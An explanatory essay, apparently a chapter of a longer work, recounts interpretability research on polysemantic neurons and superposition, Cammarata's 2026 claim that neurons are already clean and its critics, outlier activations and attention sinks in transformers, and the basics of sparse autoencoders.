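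4. Were the categories ready beforehand? A researcher who goes looking for politeness and finds it is in the position of the physicists at CERN. One who finds an unexplained pattern and then has to work out what it is has more in common with Priestley.

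## The neuron that responds to cats and cars

InceptionV1 is a network that Google engineers built in 2014 to sort photographs into a thousand categories. One of its neurons, number 55 in layer 4e, responds strongly to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Interpretability researchers long used it as their standard example of a neuron with several unrelated functions. In October 2026, one of the people who had made it famous argued that it has a single function that they had all missed.

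### The observation

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argued that people can understand a network by studying its neurons and the connections between them. They used two main methods to find out what a neuron responds to. One was to run many photographs through the network and look at those that activated the neuron most. The other, called feature visualisation, starts from a meaningless picture and changes it step by step to raise the neuron's activation. Everything in the finished picture is there because it made the neuron respond more, so the method shows a cause as well as a correlation.

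For neuron 4e:55, feature visualisation produced images of a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron responded to each of these separately, not to "some subtle shared feature". They used the term "polysemantic" for neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

Elsewhere, the same article sets a higher standard of evidence, giving seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. The researchers tried artificial curves of many shapes and angles, rotated photographs to see when one neuron stopped responding and the next one started, and checked that later neurons used the output to detect circles and spirals. They also set the multipliers of a curve detector by hand and got something that behaved much like the original. For the cat-and-car neuron, the visualisation is the article's only evidence against a shared feature.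 Showing that there is no shared feature is hard, because it requires ruling out every property that cats and cars might share, including those nobody has thought of.

Polysemantic neurons threatened the whole programme. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, that single connection stands for 25 possible relations, which a researcher cannot examine one at a time.

### A car feature among dog neurons

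Olah and colleagues also suggested why such neurons form, based on a different part of InceptionV1. In layer 4c they found a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. They expected the next layer to have a car detector too. Instead, the car neuron connected to several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs.

The network had a neuron for cars alone and then mixed its signal with others. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that the mixing was, "in some sense, deliberate". If the network had never separated cars from dogs, poor learning might explain why its neurons responded to both. They suggested that the mixing saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, so a later layer can usually determine which was present. They named the phenomenon superposition.

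The article discusses Kuhn, though not his account of discovery. It says that Kuhn's description of fields without a paradigm feels "eerily reminiscent of interpretability today", because researchers did not agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. It applies "extraordinary science", Kuhn's term for fields in crisis, to fields without a paradigm as well. It credits Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, with pointing out the parallel.

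Their remedy was to study a network as biologists study an organism, by making claims about small parts of it that experiments could disprove. Someone who understands a circuit, their word for a group of connected features, should be able to predict the effect of editing its connections. The car circuit could be tested this way, because the superposition account implies that some later part of the network recovers the car signal from the dog neurons.

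### Three features in two dimensions

Simple arithmetic shows how superposition could work. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store features for cars, dogs and boats. The network can give each feature its own direction, spaced 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for cars, (−0.5, 0.87) for dogs and (−0.5, −0.87) for boats. To store a picture, it adds up the directions of the features the picture contains. To read a feature back, a later layer measures the strength of the activations along that feature's direction.

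| Picture contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for cars | Reading for dogs | Reading for boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A dog | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A boat | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A car and a dog | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer replaces negative numbers with zero, as the neurons in InceptionV1 do, it perfectly recovers any feature that appears alone. When a car and a dog appear together, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three features appear, it recovers nothing. The scheme therefore works well when the features rarely occur together. It also makes individual neurons hard to interpret, because neuron 1 changes for all three features even though each has its own direction.

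Larger layers gain much more from this. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n.

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic and Harvard trained toy networks to compress invented features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were common, a network with five features and two dimensions stored only the two most important ones. As the researchers made the features rarer, it stored four and eventually all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon. The experiment shows that training can produce superposition when features are rare enough, but not how much of it a network like InceptionV1 contains, because nobody has a list of that network's features to check against.

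A polysemantic neuron also doesn't have to be the result of superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways one can arise. The simplest is that the features lie at right angles to one another but not along the neurons. The directions (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example of polite requests are at right angles. If a network used them for two features, both neurons would respond to both features, even though the features don't outnumber the neurons.

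Many researchers nevertheless accepted superposition as the main explanation and stopped trying to interpret individual neurons. They turned to sparse autoencoders, which are meant to recover the features that are mixed together in the neurons' activations.

### Cammarata's second look

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, later joined the interpretability company Goodfire and spent months re-examining the old evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that he and the rest of the field had misread it.

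He begins with the car circuit. He and Olah had thought that the network stored the car signal in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. "But nothing reads that combination," he now writes. He never saw another circuit of this kind, and he knows of no other published example.

According to the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) in *推翻一切！* (2026), Cammarata reached this view after his team used software agents to trace the car signal and cut connections one at a time. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, as with a car seen from the front or a dog looking at the photographer. The signal then continues to later neurons, some of which respond to cars and some to dogs. On this account, later layers do use the neurons' output, but as evidence that something is facing forwards, and they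 do not have to recover a hidden car signal from it.

Cammarata has a similar explanation for neuron 4e:55, which he now thinks detects a V shape. According to Leiphone, it also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, to flames and to the spreading jets of water from a fireboat, while round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. He blames feature visualisation for the original mistake. InceptionV1 learned from many pictures of cats and dogs, so a search for the picture that most activates a neuron tends to add whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron detects. His team constrained the search to follow how real photographs activate the network, and they looked at what suppresses a neuron as well as what excites it.

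Foxes and flames are good evidence for the V shape because the old description, "cat faces, cat legs and car fronts", gives no reason to expect them. The round shapes are weaker evidence because InceptionV1 turns negative values into zero before passing them on, so later layers receive the same zero for a ball as for anything else that fails to excite the neuron. The round shapes still help show what the neuron computes before that step. A stricter test would be to draw plain Vs of different widths and angles and measure the neuron's response, as Olah and colleagues did for curves.

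Not every polysemantic neuron has such a neat common shape. For most of the others, Cammarata proposes an explanation he calls recursive generalisation. Early in training a neuron responds to one thing, then to related things, then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron was mixing two unrelated things.

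A long enough chain can connect almost any two things, which is a problem for this explanation. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron that first responded to the yellow flowers of oilseed rape and later to broccoli, by way of yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields. Cammarata has better evidence than a plausible story, because he can save copies of a network during training and watch the stages appear. But to show that the stages are more than a series of accidents, he would have to predict what a neuron will respond to next.

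### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata also asked why the researchers who first studied the last layer of InceptionV1 could interpret almost none of its neurons. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same photographs, but with ordinary improvements that designers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret in the new version. This should not have happened if a shortage of neurons had caused the original difficulty, because the new version had no more of them.

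However, the behaviour of neurons in the improved network is only indirect evidence about the original. For more direct evidence, Cammarata retrained the original design and followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret. He reports that they too were coming to respond to neighbouring features.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons. For example, one had a single neuron for cars in general, while a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. In the most extreme experiment, which Leiphone describes, he cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. He expected the ten neurons to respond to unrelated things if superposition were real. Instead, one neuron responded to the curves and rings that ten separate detectors had handled before, and two others responded to round shapes in general.

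This last result is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. In the toy networks of 2022, superposition appeared only when features were rare. Curves and edges are in nearly every photograph, so the theory predicts that a very narrow early layer would keep a few broad, common features and drop the rest. Narrowing a late layer, where features are rarer, such as particular breeds of dog, would be a fairer test.

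Some evidence from the original InceptionV1 also points the other way. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that researchers had missed when they looked only at neurons. It also found that some neurons nobody had been able to interpret contribute to interpretable features. If those results are sound, at least part of what the network represents is spread over several neurons, even in the layers that Olah and colleagues studied most closely.

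### From almost none to nearly all

Cammarata's team then audited a language model, Alibaba's open Qwen3-32B. They counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. They estimate that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, and about 7% have two related functions. They do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

Three years earlier, attempts to interpret neurons in language models had gone poorly. Researchers at Anthropic asked a rater to score the neurons of a small language model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a project that Cammarata had started used one language model to describe the neurons of another, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

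| | Network | What was scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | One-layer language model | Whole neurons, on a scale from 0 to 14 | Median of 0 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | An older language model | Whole neurons, with automatic descriptions | About 1.7% interpretable |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Each pole of a neuron | About 90% with one main job |

These figures come from different networks and count different units, so they do not measure a change in one quantity. A model with a single layer may have little room to build up clean concepts in stages. The choice of unit also matters, because a neuron that is strongly positive for cats and strongly negative for invoices counts as one unit with two unrelated meanings if we count neurons, but as two clean units if we count its positive and negative poles separately.

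Whether a neuron responds to one kind of thing also depends on whether its weaker activations count. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If the weaker responses count, the answer depends on whether a steam engine is the same sort of thing as a famous ship. In the samples his team examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small and included only strong activations. Cammarata doubts that a single score is important at all, and he kept the 90% figure partly because early readers felt lost without a number.

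Finally, the tools had improved, though they still made mistakes. The audit software examined only the words before a neuron responded, so the *Titanic* neuron seemed to have some unrelated functions when it was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". Someone would have to apply the same test to the old models and the new one to find out how much of the rise from 1.7% to 90% comes from the networks and how much from the measurement.

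In November 2026 Goodfire published a more technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues including Cammarata and McGrath. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They argue that researchers can therefore concentrate on strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

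They then sorted each neuron's strong activations by the computation they belonged to, based on which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. Next, software agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested how useful these were. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage they thought such a replacement could repair.

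The 73% is the more impressive number. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a description as vague as "places in America" would usually distinguish passages about Colorado from passages about something else. The repair experiment tests whether a description captures enough of the neuron's behaviour for the rest of the network to keep working.

Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also say that whether a given neuron is polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept. That is a surprisingly large concession, since the dispute is about whether most neurons have a single concept.

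### The "John" neuron

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying how neurons affect a model's output. In the models they studied, each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total, from which the model eventually predicts the next word. They interpreted these contributions and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

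Their best example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active when the model reads about John the Ripper, a well-known password-cracking program, and when it reads about the author of the fourth Gospel, whom tradition calls John. In both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. Much of the earlier research relied on automated descriptions of what activates a neuron, and the description for this one does not mention John.

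Someone who looked only at the inputs would probably call this neuron polysemantic, because computer security and the New Testament have little obvious connection. Looking at the output gives it one short, accurate label. The automated description, like the label "polite requests" on an invented direction, covered only the inputs, so it missed the neuron's effect on the output.

Still, the "John" neuron supplies a name that two otherwise unrelated subjects happen to share. Whether that is one concept or two facts with the same answer depends on how we define a concept. The 1% figure is also consistent with the old observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because it measures how often a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once. The "John" neuron can respond to very different inputs without ever doing that.

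In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons are useful. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did this better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training. This last use comes close to Hacking's test because the auditor used neurons to investigate something else.

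### What the critics dispute

The critics mostly accept that many neurons are easier to read than researchers thought, but they object to the conclusions Cammarata draws from this. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives the views of three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture of the field. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

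Hilton's figure can be compatible with Cammarata's 90%. Labels for single neurons do not explain how thousands of them together produce an answer, just as a person might know nearly every word in a language and still be unable to follow a physics textbook written in it. Cammarata himself says that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons were generally related to the fact.

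In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models to measure how many neurons each must keep active per token (a word or part of a word) to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits Goodfire's claim that a minority of neurons accounts for most of a model's computation. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has so many more neurons. Even if all 286,000 were clean, an explanation of one prediction that listed them would be of little use.

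They also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from the way the model sorts text before the neurons receive it. They have not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire studied, where the sorting depends less on the text. They also have not tested the 90% figure, but they plan to do so with a separate labelling study.

The choice of text that researchers use is another concern. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate how models behave in unexpected situations. A neuron that does one thing across ordinary text may do something else in an unusual conversation, and a description based on ordinary text would not reveal this.

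### Priestley's mistake in reverse

The dispute partly resembles the history of oxygen. Priestley and Lavoisier produced much the same gas in much the same way but disagreed about what it was. Researchers likewise accept that 4e:55 responds to cats and cars but disagree about why. A standard method helped to mislead the chemists, who always added the same dose of nitric oxide. If Cammarata is right, feature visualisation also helped to mislead researchers, because it kept adding fur. The negative side of the neuron's response resembles the weak magnetic bands on the sea floor that Mason and Raff's contemporaries left out of their models.

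But Priestley had found something new and gave it the name of something familiar. If Cammarata is right, he and Olah made the opposite mistake in 2020, when they took an ordinary case of a network grouping similar things together for a new phenomenon. In that case, there was no superposition in InceptionV1 to discover, and the better comparison is with the BICEP2 telescope team, who mistook dust for gravitational waves. This would not refute superposition in general, since the toy networks plainly have it.

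It is also too early to cast Cammarata as Lavoisier, because Kuhn considers a discovery complete only when other scientists have adjusted their expectations, and Cammarata's colleagues have not yet done so. Both Goodfire publications describe the study of neurons as "normal science", but normal science in Kuhn's sense requires a shared paradigm, and researchers in this field still disagree about whether to study neurons at all. To his credit, Cammarata did change his mind, unlike Priestley.

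The word "polysemantic" made the original mistake, if it was one, easier to make. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one possible explanation for it, as many researchers do. But *Zoom In* defines a polysemantic feature as one that responds to "multiple unrelated latent variables", and nobody can observe that two things are unrelated. The same article describes a neuron that responds to dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, and does not call it polysemantic, because both are dog heads. This neuron is classified differently from 4e:55 because of a judgement about which pictures belong together.

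Calling the neuron "polysemantic" was therefore already an interpretation. The observation, which still stands, is that the neuron is strongly active for certain photographs. Even "it responds to cats and cars" goes slightly beyond that, because it sorts the photographs by the objects in them. If the V-shape account is correct, someone who had sorted the same photographs by outline in 2020 would have described them as "pointed shapes" and seen nothing odd about the neuron.

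## Outlier activations in language models

Researchers disagreed about what neuron 4e:55 responded to, but they did not know at first whether the outlier activations in language models were related to the input at all. Between 2019 and 2024, several groups came across very large values or very uneven attention in these models. Most were working on something else, and they gave their findings different names.

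Most language models are transformers, networks that keep a list of numbers for each token and update it layer by layer. Each place in the list is called a dimension. BERT-base, which Google released in 2018, has 768 dimensions.

### Outlier dimensions in BERT

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) examined layer normalisation, a step that rescales each token's list of numbers, then multiplies each dimension by one learned weight and adds another. In BERT-base, the weights for dimensions 308 and 381 were at least three standard deviations from the average in half or more of the layers. Setting the 48 weights for these dimensions to zero raised the model's prediction error from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing 48 weights elsewhere raised it only to 2.31.

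Removing the two outlier dimensions after BERT had been trained on standard language tasks lowered its scores by up to 44 points. When the researchers removed them before that training, scores fell by at most 2.9 points, so further training could largely make up for the loss. The researchers could not explain why the outliers were there.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found similar outliers a few months later while studying cosine similarity, a common measure of how similarly a model represents two tokens. It compares the directions of the tokens' lists of numbers, so one very large dimension can outweigh the rest. For example, the lists (1, 2, 180) and (−2, 1, 180) have a similarity above 0.999, but without the third number their similarity is zero. In two layers of the model XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the average similarity between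 tokens.

Timkey and van Schijndel called these outliers "rogue dimensions" and found that they responded especially to full stops and to the first position in a text. Removing them barely changed the predictions of XLNet or GPT-2, whereas Kovaleva and colleagues had raised XLNet's error from 5.2 to 8.4 by disabling two dimensions. The results need not conflict, because Timkey and van Schijndel removed a dimension from one late layer at a time, while Kovaleva and colleagues removed theirs from every layer. Kovaleva and colleagues had also found that removing BERT's outliers from the last layer alone did little harm.

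By then other researchers had linked such outliers to rare words, to layer normalisation and to the way models encode position. Timkey and van Schijndel called for someone to unify these accounts.

### Outliers that broke low-precision arithmetic

Engineers encountered the outliers as a practical problem. To save memory, they often store a model's numbers as whole numbers from −127 to 127, scaled so that the largest value becomes 127. If the largest value is 3, then 0.2 is stored as 8 and comes back as 0.19. If a single value of 60 is added, then 0.2 is stored as 0 and its original value is lost.

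*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) found that this method failed in models of about 6.7 billion parameters or more. Some values in these models were up to 20 times larger than those in other dimensions. A text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 of these outliers, all in the same six dimensions. Setting those dimensions to zero raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 600 to 1,000%, while removing the same number of random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%.

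The researchers checked models from three different training programs to make sure that the outliers were not caused by a software bug. They dealt with the outliers by storing those dimensions at higher precision, which they could do without explaining what the outliers did. They called these dimensions "outlier features", using "feature" to mean any dimension.

### Somewhere to put the attention

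The explanation came from attention, which moves information between tokens in a transformer. Each layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head scores the available tokens and converts the scores into weights. It then multiplies each available token's values, which are numbers computed from that token, by the token's weight and adds up the results.

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Kevin Clark and colleagues noticed that an oddly large share of BERT's attention, more than half in layers 6 to 10, went to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. One head linked objects to their verbs, but for words that were not nouns, it mostly attended to the separator. They guessed that attending to the separator was a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function did not apply. In support, they calculated that small changes in attention to the separator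 would hardly alter BERT's output.

*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) connected this guess to the outliers. It found that more than 97% of the outliers in BERT's late layers occurred at separators, full stops and commas. A head associated with the worst outlier dimension gave nearly all its attention to such tokens. Their values were close to zero, so the head added almost nothing. The same thing happened in a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. Its outliers occurred on uninformative patches, often in the background.

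Three months later, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, approached the subject through the problem of running chatbots indefinitely while keeping only the latest tokens in memory. The models failed as soon as the first tokens of the text dropped out of memory. With only the latest 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158. With the first four and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered rather than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens "attention sinks".

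Both groups blamed softmax, the formula that converts scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are always positive and add up to one. As a made-up example, suppose a head receives four tokens with values 0, 4, −2 and 6.

| Situation | Scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match, no sink | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25% each | 2 |
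| No match, first token is a sink | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 98%, then 0.7% each | 0.05 |
| Match with the last token | 5, 0, 0, 9 | 1.8%, 0%, 0%, 98.2% | 5.9 |

In the first row, the head has found nothing relevant but still adds 2 to the token's list. Lowering all the scores by the same amount would not help, because softmax depends only on the differences between them, so four scores of −5 also give 25% each. A high score for the first token solves the problem as long as that token's value is near zero, and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) confirmed that the first token's values are unusually small. The head can still respond to a real match, as in the last row.

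Xiao and colleagues suggested that the first token usually becomes the sink because every later token can see it. Bondarenko and colleagues explained how sinks could lead to huge activations:

1. To give other tokens almost no weight, a head needs a large gap between its scores.
2. Layer normalisation shrinks large numbers before they reach the head, so an earlier layer has to produce very large ones to create that gap.
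3. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the gap wider.

They tested this by retraining BERT with a softmax that could output exact zeros. The largest outlier fell from about 735 to 20, and perplexity after conversion to 8-bit numbers fell from 1,294 to 4.55. A much weaker version of the change left the outliers almost as large as before.

### Registers and massive activations

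Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) reported outliers in vision models in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, which appeared in the same month as Xiao and colleagues' paper. They had been puzzled that a method for finding objects worked well with DINO but badly with its successor, DINOv2. In DINOv2, about 2% of patches had activations roughly ten times larger overall than the rest, usually in plain areas where a patch resembled its neighbours.

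Darcet and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. The probes correctly located only 22.8% of the outlier patches in the picture, against 41.7% of the others. But they identified the type of aircraft from a single outlier patch 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary patch. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model discards what an uninformative patch shows and uses the space to store information about the whole picture. They then added a few extra tokens, called registers, that did not correspond to any part of the picture. The outliers disappeared from the patches, and DINOv2's score on one object-finding test rose from 35.3 to 55.4.

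Xiao and colleagues noticed the resemblance almost at once. In an appendix, they argued that the outlier patches, BERT's separator token and the first token in a language model were all examples of the same phenomenon.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, tied the sinks to individual activations. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four enormous values among about 40,000. The largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. They occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The researchers changed these values in the layer where they first appear:

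| Change to LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |

The model's performance depended on the activations being large, but not on their varying. Sun and colleagues concluded that the activations act as biases, constant terms like the *b* in *y* = *Wx* + *b*. After layer normalisation, a token with two massive activations looks much the same whatever word it is, for the same reason that the lists containing 180 looked alike. Later heads can therefore learn to give it a high score. When the researchers trained a small GPT-2 with explicit constants for each head to attend to, the massive activations did not form.

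They also questioned Darcet and colleagues' interpretation. In models trained with registers, they replaced every register's contents with averages over 10,000 pictures, and the largest model's accuracy stayed at 87.0%. So these registers also seem to act as constants. However, Darcet and colleagues had probed outlier patches in a model without registers and found that they contained information about the picture. A probe cannot show whether the model used that information. The replacement test, in turn, measured only how well the models classified pictures.

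There is more than one kind of outlier activation. Sun and colleagues looked for Dettmers and colleagues' outlier features in two LLaMA2 models and found 10 in one and 25 in the other, none in the same dimensions as the massive activations. Outlier features are large at many tokens, while massive activations occur at very few. The need for a sink explains why a few uninformative tokens would be unusual, but it does not obviously explain a dimension that is large nearly everywhere.

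### Removing the sink

If heads use sinks because they have no other way to add nothing, giving them another way should remove the sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by multiplying each head's output by a learned gate, a number that can be close to zero. Models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sink.

Another remedy is to add 1 to the total that softmax divides by. Four scores of −5 then give weights of 0.7% each instead of 25%, and the output in the invented example falls from 2 to 0.05. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proved that adding a term to this total is exactly equivalent to using a gate. In the example, the gate is 0.026, which reduces each weight from 25% to 0.7%. In an early trial by Xiao and colleagues, adding 1 reduced a small model's reliance on the first tokens but did not end it. The later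 work uses a learned term instead of a fixed 1, which may matter.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax makes a sink necessary in an artificial task where a model must act only at a trigger. Everywhere else, a one-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention on the first token. A model whose attention weights need not add up to one did about as well without a sink. The gated models suggest that softmax also causes sinks in ordinary language models.

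The connection between sinks and massive activations is looser than it seemed in 2024. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that changing the normalisation could suppress massive activations while leaving the sinks in place. They could also suppress either one without making the model's predictions worse. They concluded that the two occur together largely because of the transformer's design.

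This leaves open whether massive activations or attention sinks come first. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that massive activations appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. But the order may be different during training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a proposal that when many later tokens attend to one token, it receives training signals from all of them, which make its activations grow. When researchers weakened those signals, the massive activations shrank but the sinks remained. On this account, sinks help create massive activations during training, even if the activations appear in earlier layers of the finished model.

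Researchers know more about how outlier activations arise in a trained model. Mao, Chen and colleagues found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) that a single dimension of the input to one block of neurons controls whether they appear. Layers near the end then cancel them by adding large numbers of the opposite sign.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks keep tokens from becoming hard to tell apart. Each round of attention mixes information between tokens, and sinks limit how much each head mixes in. This explanation competes with the idea that sinks are merely a dump for unwanted attention, but it is compatible with the softmax account because it explains why a head would benefit from doing nothing, which softmax makes impossible without a sink. It also seems to fit Sun, Canziani and colleagues'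 finding that sinks depend on the lengths of the training texts, because longer texts give a head more tokens to mix.

### Outliers and X-rays

Transformers contained outliers before anyone identified them, just as laboratories had produced X-rays before Röntgen recognised them. In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh reported that almost any two words in GPT-2's final layer looked nearly identical when compared by cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel later traced this to the rogue dimensions. Ethayarajh had measured an effect of the outliers without identifying them, like the investigator who saw the glow before Röntgen did.

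The outliers also cast doubt on earlier work, as X-rays had. Studies that used cosine similarity had often measured only a handful of dimensions when researchers meant to measure all of them. Timkey and van Schijndel rescaled every dimension to the same average and spread, a remedy that corresponds to the physicists' lead shielding. The models' similarity scores then agreed better with human judgements. Standard practice had also hidden the sinks. According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), many studies of attention excluded special tokens such as the separator, which received much of the attention.

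The comparison with Röntgen fails because the events happened in a different order. Röntgen saw the glow first and then worked out what caused it. Clark and colleagues had a roughly correct idea of what the attention sinks were for in 2019, two years before Kovaleva and colleagues published the outlier dimensions and four years before Bondarenko and colleagues connected the two. But their idea did not predict huge activations, so this was not a what-that discovery like that of the Higgs boson either. Different groups had found parts of the observation and parts of the explanation before anyone realised that the parts were related. Like the discovery of oxygen in Kuhn's account, this one has a range of dates and no single discoverer.

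### Whether the outliers are features

Massive activations are poor candidates for features, even on the broad definition that includes properties of the computation. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averaged 2,557 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of only 141, and fixing it at its average did not hurt the model's performance. Because the activation is nearly constant, it carries little information about what a text says.

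The activation's position does depend on the text, because the first full stop may come early or late. Later heads respond to this position, so one could say that the activation represents "this token is available as a sink", a property of the computation. That seems to stretch the word "represent". In the GPT-2 experiment, learned constants that received no input took over the activation's function, and few people would say that the *b* in *y* = *Wx* + *b* represents anything.

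Levinstein and Herrmann asked for information that the network uses. The network does use massive activations, but they carry almost no information.

A researcher who looked only at the inputs that produce massive activations in LLaMA2-7B would label them "first token, and first full stop or line break", which would wrongly suggest that the model was tracking punctuation. Kovaleva and colleagues did not need a label to show that BERT relied on dimensions 308 and 381, because they only had to remove those dimensions and measure how much performance fell. Researchers still did not know what such outliers did, and the explanation they eventually found for massive activations described their function in the model rather than what they represented.

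## Features extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers found outlier activations by accident, but they also have a deliberate method for finding things in a network before anyone can say what they are. They train a sparse autoencoder, which picks out thousands or millions of directions and identifies each only by a number. People, or other language models, then try to name the directions. The best-known examples come from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports a direction in the model that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

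### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that converts the activations from one layer of another network into a longer list of numbers, called latents, and learns to reconstruct the original activations from them. Nearly all the latents are zero. The list's extra length leaves room to separate features that superposition may have mixed together.

The part that produces the longer list is the encoder. For each latent, it multiplies the activations x by a set of learned weights w, adds a learned constant b, and replaces a negative result with zero:

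fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the activations. Each latent has its own direction d, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the latents' values, along with another constant c:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a very large number of activations:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

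The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The second is a penalty that grows with the latents' values and pushes most of them to zero. The researchers choose λ, which sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

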